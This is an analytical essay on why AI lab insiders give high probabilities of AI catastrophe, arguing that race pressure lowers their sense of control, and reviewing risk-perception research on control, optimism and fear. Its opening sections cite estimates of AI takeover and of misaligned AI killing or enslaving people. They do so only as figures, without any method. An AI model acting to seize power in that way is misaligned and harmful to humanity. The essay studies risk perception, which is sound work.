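# Competition in AI Development and Insiders' Sense of Control over the Outcome

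## The low-control explanation and the kinds of control it involves

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some insiders, meaning people who lead, work at or have recently left these labs, think that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Several insiders' catastrophe estimates, the probabilities they give for such an outcome, are 10% or more.

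Insiders' high catastrophe estimates are puzzling because research on how people judge risk finds that a hazard usually seems smaller to those who know it well and feel able to control it, and few people know AI better than those who build it. The low-control explanation is that insiders give high estimates partly because competition leaves them feeling little control. A company or country that slows down may fall behind a rival, which creates an incentive to move faster or take less care. This incentive is called race pressure. An insider who feels it can know the technology well and still feel unable to decide what happens with it.

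### A sample of insiders' estimates

Paul Christiano gave one of the most recent estimates. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) on 16 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A takeover here means that AI systems seize power from humanity, which need not involve killing everyone. He said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

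Six days earlier, in a public lecture in Toronto, Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*). He compared the odds of a takeover to a coin flip for the fastest and easiest path of development. These numbers need not conflict with the 10%, since the 20% covers more kinds of harm and the coin flip assumes a faster pace.

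On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). At a conference on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Amodei answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), though that phrase doesn't specify the kind of harm or the period.

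Nobody has a scientific way to work out these odds. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling. A feeling of powerlessness can therefore affect these numbers more than it could affect an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge. Some people also doubt the motives behind the figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Statements from a few people who chose to speak in public also cannot establish what insiders think on average.

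### The four premises

A hypothetical engineer at a frontier lab trusts her own safety work, but she cannot slow her company, and her company cannot slow its rivals. For the low-control explanation to apply to her and her colleagues, four things must be true.

1. Perceived control lowers judged risk. Perceived control is how far a person believes that their own actions, or those of a group they belong to, can change an outcome. The more the engineer thinks she can do about a hazard, the less likely she should find it.

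2. This also holds for dangers that everyone shares. A driver who feels in control may think a crash less likely for herself than for other drivers. Extinction would take the engineer along with everyone else, so a finding about personal risks carries over only if it does not rest on comparing oneself with other people.

3. Race pressure leaves insiders perceiving little control. This is a statement about what insiders believe, whether or not they are right. It would be false if most of them thought mainly of the safety work they do well and seldom of the race.

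4. That perception raises their estimates. The engineer could feel powerless and also give a high estimate without the feeling having caused the estimate. Perhaps she thinks that nobody knows how to keep very capable AI in check. She would then give a high figure even if her company had no rivals at all.

Low perceived control could raise an estimate by plain inference. Suppose the engineer gives catastrophe a 20% chance if the companies keep racing and a 4% chance if they all slow down, and suppose she thinks it 75% likely that the race goes on. Her estimate is then

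0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%.

If she thought the companies could and would slow down together, she would put less weight on the 20% and her total would be lower. She is right to reason this way, since the future of the race is evidence about the outcome. Christiano's figures have the same structure, because they rise with the pace of development he assumes.

Low perceived control could also affect her feelings. A sense of helplessness might make the danger seem greater and raise the 20% itself, even though feeling helpless is not evidence about how AI systems behave. Anyone deciding how seriously to take insiders' numbers has reason to discount an estimate that a feeling has inflated, but not one that includes a sound forecast of the race.

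### Two meanings of "reversal"

People who feel more control usually see less risk. High risk estimates from the people who build a technology reverse this pattern only if those people feel in control of it. If the insiders who give high estimates are the ones who perceive little control, they fit the pattern, as the engineer does when she worries about a race she cannot slow. In that case, only the assumption that people who build a technology feel in charge of it is wrong. That assumption is natural, and some reporting supports it. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* described most people at AI companies as "bullish" about their ability to steer the technology without damage to society, though it gave no figures.

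A true reversal would occur if people felt in control and still judged the risk high. For example, the engineer would break the rule if she could halt her company's projects at will, was sure that its rivals would follow, and still put the chance of catastrophe at 16%. The low-control explanation could not then account for her estimate.

Amodei may be a real case of someone who feels in control and still sees great danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. However, fourteen months separate this essay from his 25% estimate, and the control he described belongs to developers and governments together. In the same essay, he called a halt to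 AI development infeasible and the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He could consistently believe that the industry as a whole has a great deal of control and that Anthropic alone has much less.

A researcher needs both a catastrophe estimate and a control rating from the same person to tell a true reversal from the ordinary pattern. The control question also has to specify what the control is over and who has it.

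### Kinds of control

The engineer would have trouble answering a survey that asked only whether she felt in control, because she would say yes about the models she works on and no about the industry.

She has, or believes she has, technical control over her models, which is the ability to make them behave as intended. This is distinct from control over the pace of the industry. In her arithmetic, technical control affects how dangerous each course of events is. If every company adopted a new safety method that halved the danger of racing, from 20% to 10%, her estimate would fall from 16% to 8.5% without anyone slowing down. Some insiders are less confident than she is. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Patel reported Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds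 of controlling it. Doubts like these could produce a high estimate even if there were only one AI company, but race pressure can make them worse by leaving less time for safety work.

Individual control is how much one actor, such as an employee, a company or a state, can change the outcome while the others carry on as before. If the engineer resigns and her company replaces her, the estimate stays at 16%. If her company alone slows down, and this cuts the chance of a continued race from 75% to 70%, the estimate falls only to 15.2%.

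Low individual control gives insiders a partial reply to a common objection to their warnings. Wilkins asked why researchers like Christiano, if they believed that their company's products could wipe out humanity, would not spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls." The engineer can reply that sabotage or resignation at one company would leave the race, and most of the danger, in place. But this reply covers only the effects of leaving, and someone may refuse to take part in a dangerous project even if refusing would not change the outcome. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said in September 2026 that he was leaving rather than contribute to the race.

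Collective control is how much all the competing actors could change the outcome by acting together. If all the companies in the example slowed down, the engineer's estimate would fall by 12 percentage points, to 4%, compared with a fall of 0.8 points if only her company slowed down. Collective control can therefore be large even when each actor's individual control is small. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said in August 2026 interview remarks published by Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they all agreed to, but that the heads of the labs want to take only steps that others take too. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano said a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone working at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he did not say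 how many of them favour it.

Companies can exercise collective control among themselves, and so can states. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) includes a step for each in its plan for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The first step, which any company can take alone, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. Second, he proposed that frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

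Perceived control can be higher or lower than actual control in each of these cases. If the engineer's tests miss faults in her models, she has less technical control than she thinks. If her colleagues want to slow down as much as she does but each assumes the others would refuse, they have more collective control than any of them believes. The low-control explanation depends only on perceived control, because a mistaken sense of powerlessness could raise an estimate as easily as an accurate one. Actual control affects what the engineer and her company could do about the danger.

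### The competitors in late 2026

Two rivalries produce the race pressure. One is commercial. Karpf, a critic of the industry, writes that the companies compete for market share and investors' money, and he judged in September that Anthropic was winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). The main American competitors met at the White House on 29 September 2026, represented by executives including the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and OpenAI's president. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia also attended (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord did not end the competition, and Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to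 press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The other rivalry is between the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Insiders mention both rivalries, often together. A reporter explained in a broadcast carried by TPT, a public television station, that Coxon left Anthropic because he had concluded that competition and the race with China prevent any company from building AI safely.

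The US government could impose the same limits on all the American companies. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. No authority could impose limits on both the United States and China, and each would have to check that the other was keeping its word. Even if the engineer's company and its American rivals all agreed to slow down, she would still have to worry about the rivalry with China.

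Weak security links the two rivalries. Christiano argued that if an American lab slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and use them to race ahead. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that better security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, a company that slows down cannot be sure that no one else will steal its most advanced work and continue it.

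## Perceived control and judgments of one's own risk

People who believe they can prevent a harm tend to think it less likely to happen to them. Studies that compare people with one another have found this repeatedly, mostly for illnesses and accidents, and are the main support for the low-control explanation's first premise, that perceived control lowers judged risk. Studies that compare hazards support the premise much less, even though they are the reason psychologists treat lack of control as a standard part of what they call dread.

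### How psychometric studies measure control

In the 1970s, psychologists wanted to know why some technologies frighten people out of proportion to their death tolls. Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power, but nuclear power often feels less safe. Researchers using the psychometric method have people rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for patterns in the average ratings.

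For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants who judged risk considered the chance of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. All participants also rated the items on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary, new and deadly each risk was.

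*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of an earlier study, with 75 Americans and wording close to the original. One of the nine scales measured control, asking whether someone already exposed to the risk and engaged in the activity could "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". On a scale from 1 (uncontrollable) to 7 (controllable), nuclear power averaged 2.19, commercial aviation 2.68 and swimming 5.56.

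This question measures how much people think they can keep themselves alive by being careful. It doesn't measure whether they think a company, a government or society could reduce the danger. Someone who thinks strict regulation would make nuclear power perfectly safe could still give it a 1, because a person living near a reactor can do little to protect herself.

### How uncontrollability joined the dread factor

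Ratings on the nine scales overlap. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that hazards people see as voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known to them. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that condenses overlapping scales into a few underlying dimensions, or factors. A scale's loading on a factor, which ranges from −1 to 1, shows how closely the scale follows that factor.

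Two factors account for most of the differences between hazards. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood, and "dread risk" covers those that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level.

In the 1978 data, control loaded mainly on the unknown factor (−0.83, meaning that controllable hazards scored low on it) and only −0.24 on dread. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost the opposite, with loadings of −0.34 on the unknown factor and −0.88 on dread. They used the same scales and hazards, but neither study had enough participants for a firm numerical comparison. The 1978 factors were also less distinct than their names suggest, since the rating of gut-level dread loaded about equally on both.

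Uncontrollability had become part of the dread factor by the early 1980s. In work from that period that used 18 risk characteristics, Slovic and his co-authors found "uncontrollable" on that factor alongside involuntary exposure, unfairly shared risks and danger to future generations. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) has the same grouping, according to Fox-Glassman and Weber.

The higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople judge it and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. This does not show that lack of control makes a hazard seem riskier, because a factor can predict perceived risk even if some of the characteristics in it do not. Across the 30 hazards in the 1978 study, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread and −0.04 with control. When Slovic and colleagues analysed a larger group of 95 laypeople, the correlations were 0.68 and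 −0.07. The averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published for 2013 give a correlation of about −0.16 between control and perceived risk, which is still weak.

The 2013 participants thought that people have a good deal of control over the risks of smoking (5.03) and handguns (4.92), but rated both among the riskiest items on the list. They thought people have less control over the risks of X-rays (3.52) and vaccinations (3.71), which they rated among the safest.

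Fox-Glassman and Weber also estimated how control relates to perceived risk with the other eight characteristics held constant. Those eight include how new a hazard is and how well the people exposed to it know its risks, so this analysis separates control from familiarity. Contrary to the premise, each additional point of controllability was associated with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, on a scale where the hazards' averages ranged from 17 to 77. This estimate deserves little weight because nine overlapping characteristics are hard to separate with only 30 hazards. Control had a correlation of −0.80 with involuntariness, so the estimate depends on the few hazards that don't fit that pattern.

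Dread and perceived risk are also different judgments. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a classic data set from this research and found that only the ratings of perceived risk tracked expected deaths. Lack of control might therefore make people dread a hazard more without making death from it seem more likely.

### Control and fear of 16 hazards

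A British survey of fear found a somewhat stronger pattern. *Investigating awareness, fear and control associated with norovirus and other pathogens* (Farkas, Green and colleagues, 2021) analysed 806 people's answers to an online questionnaire about 16 hazards. The researchers used best-worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the highest- and lowest-ranking items from short lists. They calculated a fear score and a control score for each hazard, with each set of scores adding up to 100.

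| Hazard | Fear | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Dementia | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Terrorist attack | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Fire at home | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Salmonella poisoning | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Lightning strike | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Dog bite | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Fear was generally higher for hazards that respondents felt less able to control, such as dementia and terrorism. But they felt more control over a fire at home than over any other hazard, and still feared it more than average. They felt little control over lightning but hardly feared it. The correlation between control and fear, calculated from the published scores for all 16 hazards, is about −0.34, which could arise by chance with so few hazards. The sample was also unusual, because Farkas and her co-authors invited only people who, in the previous year, had eaten shellfish and been in contact with environmental waters, such as rivers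 or the sea.

Comparisons between groups of people in the survey support the premise less. Women felt more control than men over several of the hazards, including norovirus and diabetes, and people with more education felt more control over most of them. Neither group differed significantly from others in fear. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the fear scores are relative and would not show whether one group was more afraid of everything than another.

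### Optimistic bias

Most evidence about differences between people comes from research on optimistic bias, the tendency to judge one's own risk as lower than that of comparable people. In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported this bias for a range of health problems. He found it weaker among people who had already experienced the problem and among those he prompted to think about their own risky behaviour.

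Researchers usually identify the bias in groups, because one person who claims a below-average risk may be right. If most members of a group say their risk is below the group's average, at least some of them are probably wrong.

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control had a greater optimistic bias. In an earlier version of their analysis, which covered 21 studies, the correlation was 0.49, which is large by the standards of psychology. The strength of the relationship varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, how much risk they faced and how the researchers measured the bias.

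"Control" has several meanings in this literature. Some researchers compare events that outside raters consider more or less controllable. Others ask participants how much control they have over an event, or give them a locus-of-control questionnaire, which measures how much people think their own actions determine what happens to them. Klein and Helweg-Larsen also discussed their findings in terms of primary control (changing the world to suit oneself) and secondary control (adapting oneself to the world). Only primary control would make a harm less likely.

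A correlation with optimistic bias does not establish that control lowers anyone's estimate of their own risk. The bias is a difference between two estimates:

optimistic bias = estimate of another person's risk − estimate of one's own risk.

Suppose a man puts his own risk of a car accident at 20% and the average driver's at 30%. A stronger sense of control could double that 10-point gap by lowering his own figure to 10% or by raising the average driver's to 40%. Premise 1 requires his own figure to fall.

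Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd examined this problem in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (2001). They looked for studies that had recorded the two estimates separately and found three with usable results on perceived control. Two of these, a 1994 study of three groups by van der Velde and colleagues and a 1993 study by Hoorens and Buunk, reported correlations. A negative correlation means that people who perceived more control gave lower risk estimates.

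| Participants | Harm | Correlation of control with own risk | Correlation of control with another person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 heterosexuals at lower risk | HIV infection | −0.14 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 147 gay men at higher risk | HIV infection | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| 493 heterosexuals at higher risk | HIV infection | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 84 Dutch secondary-school students | Five harms, including cancer and heart attack | −0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |

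In the remaining study, of 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, perceived control again made a significant difference only to people's estimates of their own risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concluded that control mainly affects estimates of personal risk. The gay men were an exception: those who perceived more control gave lower estimates of infection risk for themselves and for others, by about the same amount.

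These correlations are consistent in direction but small. Squaring them shows that perceived control accounts for between 2% and 11% of the variation in people's estimates of their own risk. They also have other possible explanations. A man who always uses condoms has more control over HIV infection than one who never does, and his actual risk is lower, so both his answers may be accurate. Someone who feels safe for an unrelated reason might also conclude that he is in control.

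An experiment could settle the matter by varying how much control people have while keeping everything else the same. One approach is to compare drivers with passengers, who may know the road and the car equally well but don't control the car. Frank McKenna's 1993 research similarly compared risk estimates for a car accident that leaves the driver little control, such as one caused by a burst tyre, with estimates for one that leaves a lot, such as one on a sharp bend. Driving is equally familiar in both cases. But burst tyres and sharp bends may also differ in how often they cause accidents and how serious those accidents are, so Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd left such comparisons out of their analysis. At the time of their review, they knew of no published experiment that had manipulated perceived control to see whether the optimistic bias changed.

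### The illusion of control

The illusion of control is the belief that one has much more influence over an outcome than one actually has. The outcome may even depend on chance, as when a gambler throws the dice harder in the hope of a high number.

Psychologists can produce the illusion of control fairly reliably. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) is a meta-analysis of experiments on the situations and states of mind that may cause it. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the conditions meant to induce the illusion shows more of it than about 73% of people in the comparison conditions. However, the experimenters measured the illusion in such different ways that they may have been studying several distinct phenomena.

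This result concerns the first half of the process in premise 1. It shows that circumstances can change how much control people think they have, even when their actual control stays the same. It does not show whether their risk estimates then change, so 0.62 is not the effect of control on perceived risk.

A study of students who had been through an earthquake suggests that people may stop thinking themselves safer than others when the illusion breaks down. Burger and Palmer questioned students at a university near the epicentre of a California earthquake three days afterwards, and a second group from the same university three months later. The later group thought themselves less likely than others to be seriously hurt in a natural disaster. The earlier group had no such bias, and the two groups differed only in how they rated their own risk, not other people's. The earthquake may have reminded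 students how little control they had, and may also have made it easier for them to picture themselves as victims. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found no study that had tested these explanations against each other.

### Why control might lower risk estimates

The simplest explanation is that people who feel in control expect to take precautions that work. Gerrard, Gibbons and Warner tested part of this idea with women in the US Marines. They had some of the women review their sexual history and list the contraception they had used each time, then asked them to estimate the risk of an unplanned pregnancy. These women gave lower estimates for themselves than women who had not done the exercise, but both groups gave the same estimates for other people. The researchers concluded that the exercise had drawn the women's attention to their precautions. It also made them too confident, since their estimates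 were lower than the actual pregnancy rate among similar Marines.

Another explanation is that people compare themselves with someone careless. The phrase "average person" is vague, so a respondent can imagine someone who drives drunk or never uses contraception. Helweg-Larsen asked 48 American and 35 Danish students to rate their own and the average student's risks of unplanned pregnancy, sexually transmitted disease and HIV on a scale from 0 to 100. The Americans rated their own risk at 12.6 on average and the average student's at 47.0. The Danes rated their own at 6.0 and the average student's at 13.6. In a follow-up study, Danes were more likely than Americans to say that they had no high-risk friends to compare themselves with. Imagining a careless person increases the optimistic bias by raising the estimate of other people's risk, so it can explain part of the link between control and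 the bias without supporting premise 1.

Anxiety may also affect how people judge their own risk. Dewberry and Richardson asked students how likely events were to happen to them, either just before an important exam or two to three weeks after one. The students about to sit the exam were more anxious and gave more pessimistic answers. The difference in timing accounted for 34% of the variation in estimates for themselves, but only 7% of the variation in estimates for another student. If a lack of control makes people anxious, it could also raise their estimates of their own risk. The study did not measure control, so it supports only the link between anxiety and risk estimates.

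Anticipated regret may also explain the effect of control, though this is more speculative. Someone who can prevent a harm may expect to blame herself if it happens. This might make her more careful and therefore more confident, or it might lead her to expect the worst so that bad news does not surprise her. The closest evidence concerns disappointment. Taylor and Shepperd told students that they would be tested for a medical condition and get the results in three to four weeks, and most were optimistic. When the researchers then said that the results would arrive in a few moments, students who believed the condition was serious rated their risk as no lower than the average student's, and their anxiety statistically accounted for the change. The students had no control over the result at either time, so the experiment shows that people may prepare themselves for bad news but does not test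 whether regret explains the effect of control.

### Comparing hazards and comparing people

Even if people rate less controllable hazards as more dangerous, those who feel less control over a particular hazard may not rate it as more dangerous than others do. For example, everyone might agree that flying is less controllable and more dangerous than cycling, but the passengers who feel most in control on a plane might think flying is just as dangerous as other passengers do. The low-control explanation is about people who judge the same hazard differently, so the relevant test is to compare people's judgments of that hazard.

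Slovic and his co-authors made both comparisons, across hazards and across people, with the same 95 laypeople. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who saw it as more controllable also saw it as less risky. The correlation averaged −0.09. It was −0.14 for nuclear power and 0.10 for bicycles, so people who saw bicycles as more controllable tended to see them as slightly more risky. Even dread, which had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived risk across hazards, had an average correlation of only 0.19 across people.

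Low correlations of this kind are partly a measurement problem. Careless answers cancel out when researchers average a group's ratings, but they obscure real patterns among individuals. Also, if nearly everyone gives a hazard the same rating, the ratings vary too little to correlate with anything.

The wording of the questions probably also matters. In the psychometric studies, the control question is about whether you can protect yourself, but the risk question covers deaths among everyone affected. For example, participants judging the risk of electricity had to include deaths among coal miners. A careful person may feel safe from a hazard and still know that it kills many others. In the HIV studies, both questions were about the participant's own infection, and the correlations were larger. Control seems to affect a risk estimate most when both questions are about the same outcome for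 the same person.

Most of this research also studied laypeople. Slovic and his co-authors reported that experts' risk judgments were much less related to dread and seemed to follow expected annual deaths. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th out of 30 hazards for riskiness, whereas members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first. A sense of control may therefore influence specialists less than the public, which matters when the people estimating the risk are building the technology.

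Most studies of perceived control concern personal harms, such as infection, injury or unwanted pregnancy, which a careful person can often avoid even if others do not. An individual's skill and diligence offer much less protection against a danger everyone shares.

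## Perceived control over dangers that everyone shares

Governments, companies and large groups of people have most of the control over dangers such as nuclear war and a thinning ozone layer. The National Academies' *Factors Hypothesized as Important in Understanding Risk* accordingly lists personal and institutional controllability as separate characteristics of a hazard. Premise 2 of the low-control explanation is that people judge shared dangers, too, as less risky when they perceive more control over them. Studies of ecological risk have mostly found little or no such relationship, and some surveys have found that people who feel able to do something about a shared danger worry about it more.

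### Ecological risk

*Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk* (McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic, 1995) applied the psychometric method to threats to nature. Sixty-eight students at the University of British Columbia rated 65 items, from nuclear war to scuba diving, on 30 characteristics and on general risk to natural environments. The controllability question was about "people's ability to control its impact on natural environments". This is close to collective control, whereas the standard question in earlier research was whether a person could protect herself by skill or diligence.

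Items that seemed more controllable also seemed slightly less risky, but the correlation (−0.22 across 65 items) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three related characteristics had weak positive correlations with perceived risk: how avoidable an item was (0.13), how far governments could regulate it (0.11) and whether reasonable alternatives existed (0.21). All four belonged to a single factor, avoidability, which had no correlation with perceived risk.

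| Item | Avoidability (factor score) | Risk to nature (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Meteors hitting Earth | −3.45 | 0.89 |
| Earthquakes | −2.58 | 1.28 |
| Climate change | −0.93 | 2.06 |
| Untreated sewage in oceans | 1.09 | 2.25 |
| Golf courses | 1.26 | −0.72 |
| Aerosol cans | 1.52 | 1.43 |

The students thought people could easily avoid dumping untreated sewage and could do almost nothing about meteors, yet they rated the sewage as much riskier. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999) also found that respondents considered natural hazards in general far less avoidable than technological ones but about equally risky. That analysis also used 68 respondents and 30 characteristics, and probably the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

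McDaniels and colleagues contrasted their result with research on risks to people, in which they said controllability correlated highly with riskiness. The contrast is smaller than they suggested. They cited a study of cars, but the studies of 30 varied hazards also found almost no correlation. McDaniels and colleagues suggested that people may treat control as a matter of managing a risk, separate from its size, or may think ecological risks are hard to manage at all because they result from billions of individual decisions.

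In the focus groups that helped to design the survey, some participants came close to tears, and the researchers noticed their frustration at being unable to reduce the threats. Ratings of negative emotion correlated with perceived risk at 0.90 or higher. So people can feel both helpless and alarmed about a shared danger even when ratings of controllability do not predict which dangers seem largest.

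Later research with different hazards and questions found no stronger support for the premise. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) surveyed 125 people in and around Pittsburgh about 83 environmental hazards. They asked how far governments could reduce each hazard and how far the respondent could do so individually. The government question and a question about the difficulty of regulation formed a controllability factor. With the other factors held constant, each additional unit of controllability was associated with an overall risk rating 0.06 points higher on a seven-point scale. This association is statistically significant but tiny, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the premise predicts. Respondents may have seen industrial pollution as both dangerous and easy to regulate.

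Willis and colleagues also reviewed earlier findings. *Perception of Ecological Risk to Water Environments* (McDaniels, Axelrod and colleagues, 1997), which used a larger and more diverse sample, found no significant relationship between controllability and risk. Neither did Lazo and colleagues (2000), who studied threats to ecosystems from climate change. Studies of individual control over health and safety hazards had conflicting results on the direction of the relationship.

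### Concern about climate change

All these results come from comparing hazards, whereas research on climate change compares people who judge the same hazard, usually by their beliefs about efficacy. Personal efficacy is the belief that one's own actions work, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed by acting together.

*Personal Efficacy, the Information Environment, and Attitudes Toward Global Warming and Climate Change in the United States* (Kellstedt, Zahran and Vedlitz, 2008) reports a survey of just under 1,100 American adults. Those who thought their own actions could affect the climate were more concerned about it. Better-informed respondents felt less personally responsible and were less concerned. *The Interplay Between Knowledge, Perceived Efficacy, and Concern About Global Warming and Climate Change* (Milfont, 2012) reports on a sample of New Zealanders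 surveyed three times over a year. Respondents with a greater sense of efficacy were again more concerned. Contrary to the American result, those who knew more were also more concerned.

*Perception of Environmental Risk Related to Gender, Community Socioeconomic Setting, Age* (Riechard and Peterson, 1998) reports a similar pattern among 231 school pupils aged 10 to 17 who were asked about 20 environmental hazards. Pupils who believed that their own actions determine what happens to them perceived more risk than the others.

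There are several reasons why people who feel able to act might be more concerned:

- Concern may come first. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that worry drives decisions to manage risks and that people who are not alarmed take no precautions. A worried person may therefore learn what she can do, start doing it and come to feel effective. Milfont's analysis favoured this order, with knowledge raising concern and concern raising efficacy.
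- One belief may produce both answers. Someone who thinks that climate change is natural has no reason to believe that cutting emissions would help, and may also see little danger in it.
- People may want to feel in control of what frightens them. Hornsey and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Motivated Control*, proposed that people cope with the threat of climate change partly by telling themselves that they can do something about it.
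- Advice about what to do may itself be a warning. Kwon, Yoo and Song (2020), in *Korean Consumers’ Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information*, questioned 600 adults about chemical products, then told them how to use the products safely and questioned them again. Their sense of control rose, but so did their fear and their perception of risk. There was no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice may have contributed to the change. Differences in perceived control did not predict differences in perceived risk at either stage.

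The climate surveys do not conclusively refute the premise, because they measure how concerned people are, not how likely they think disaster is. A fatalist may think disaster nearly certain and have stopped worrying about it, while someone who gives it a 5% chance may worry every day because she thinks her efforts matter.

### When powerlessness leads to denial

A sense of powerlessness might even lower the risk that people admit to. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes change behaviour and sometimes fail. In this model, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry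 it out.

Suppose a woman hears that rising seas will flood her town. If she believes that a sea wall would protect it and that she could help get one built, she tries to control the danger, perhaps by campaigning for the wall. If she believes that nothing would help, she tries to control her fear instead. She might decide that scientists are exaggerating, which would lower her stated estimate of the risk. Or she might stop reading about the subject, which would leave her estimate unchanged but make her less likely to discuss it.

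For insiders, Witte's model implies the opposite of the low-control explanation. If feeling powerless led them to deny the danger, those who felt least control would give the lowest estimates of it. But the model describes how people respond to a message, and someone who works on advanced AI every day has fewer chances to avoid the subject than someone who sees a warning on television.

Meta-analyses partially support the model. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with convincing advice about what to do, and provoked the most defensiveness when they did not. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, included only the six experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and had measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

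*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included statements about efficacy and 0.21 for those that did not. Frightening people without telling them what to do therefore worked less well, but it still worked, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Most of the messages concerned personal health, and the averages don't measure whether powerless people lower their estimates of a shared danger. Denial is a possible response to powerlessness, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the usual one.

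### Groups with less power

Differences between social groups provide evidence more favourable to the premise. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) analysed a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards to the American public. White men gave lower average ratings than white women for every hazard, while the ratings of nonwhite men and women were similar. Respondents rated risks to the public rather than to themselves, which rules out optimistic bias about oneself as a simple explanation.

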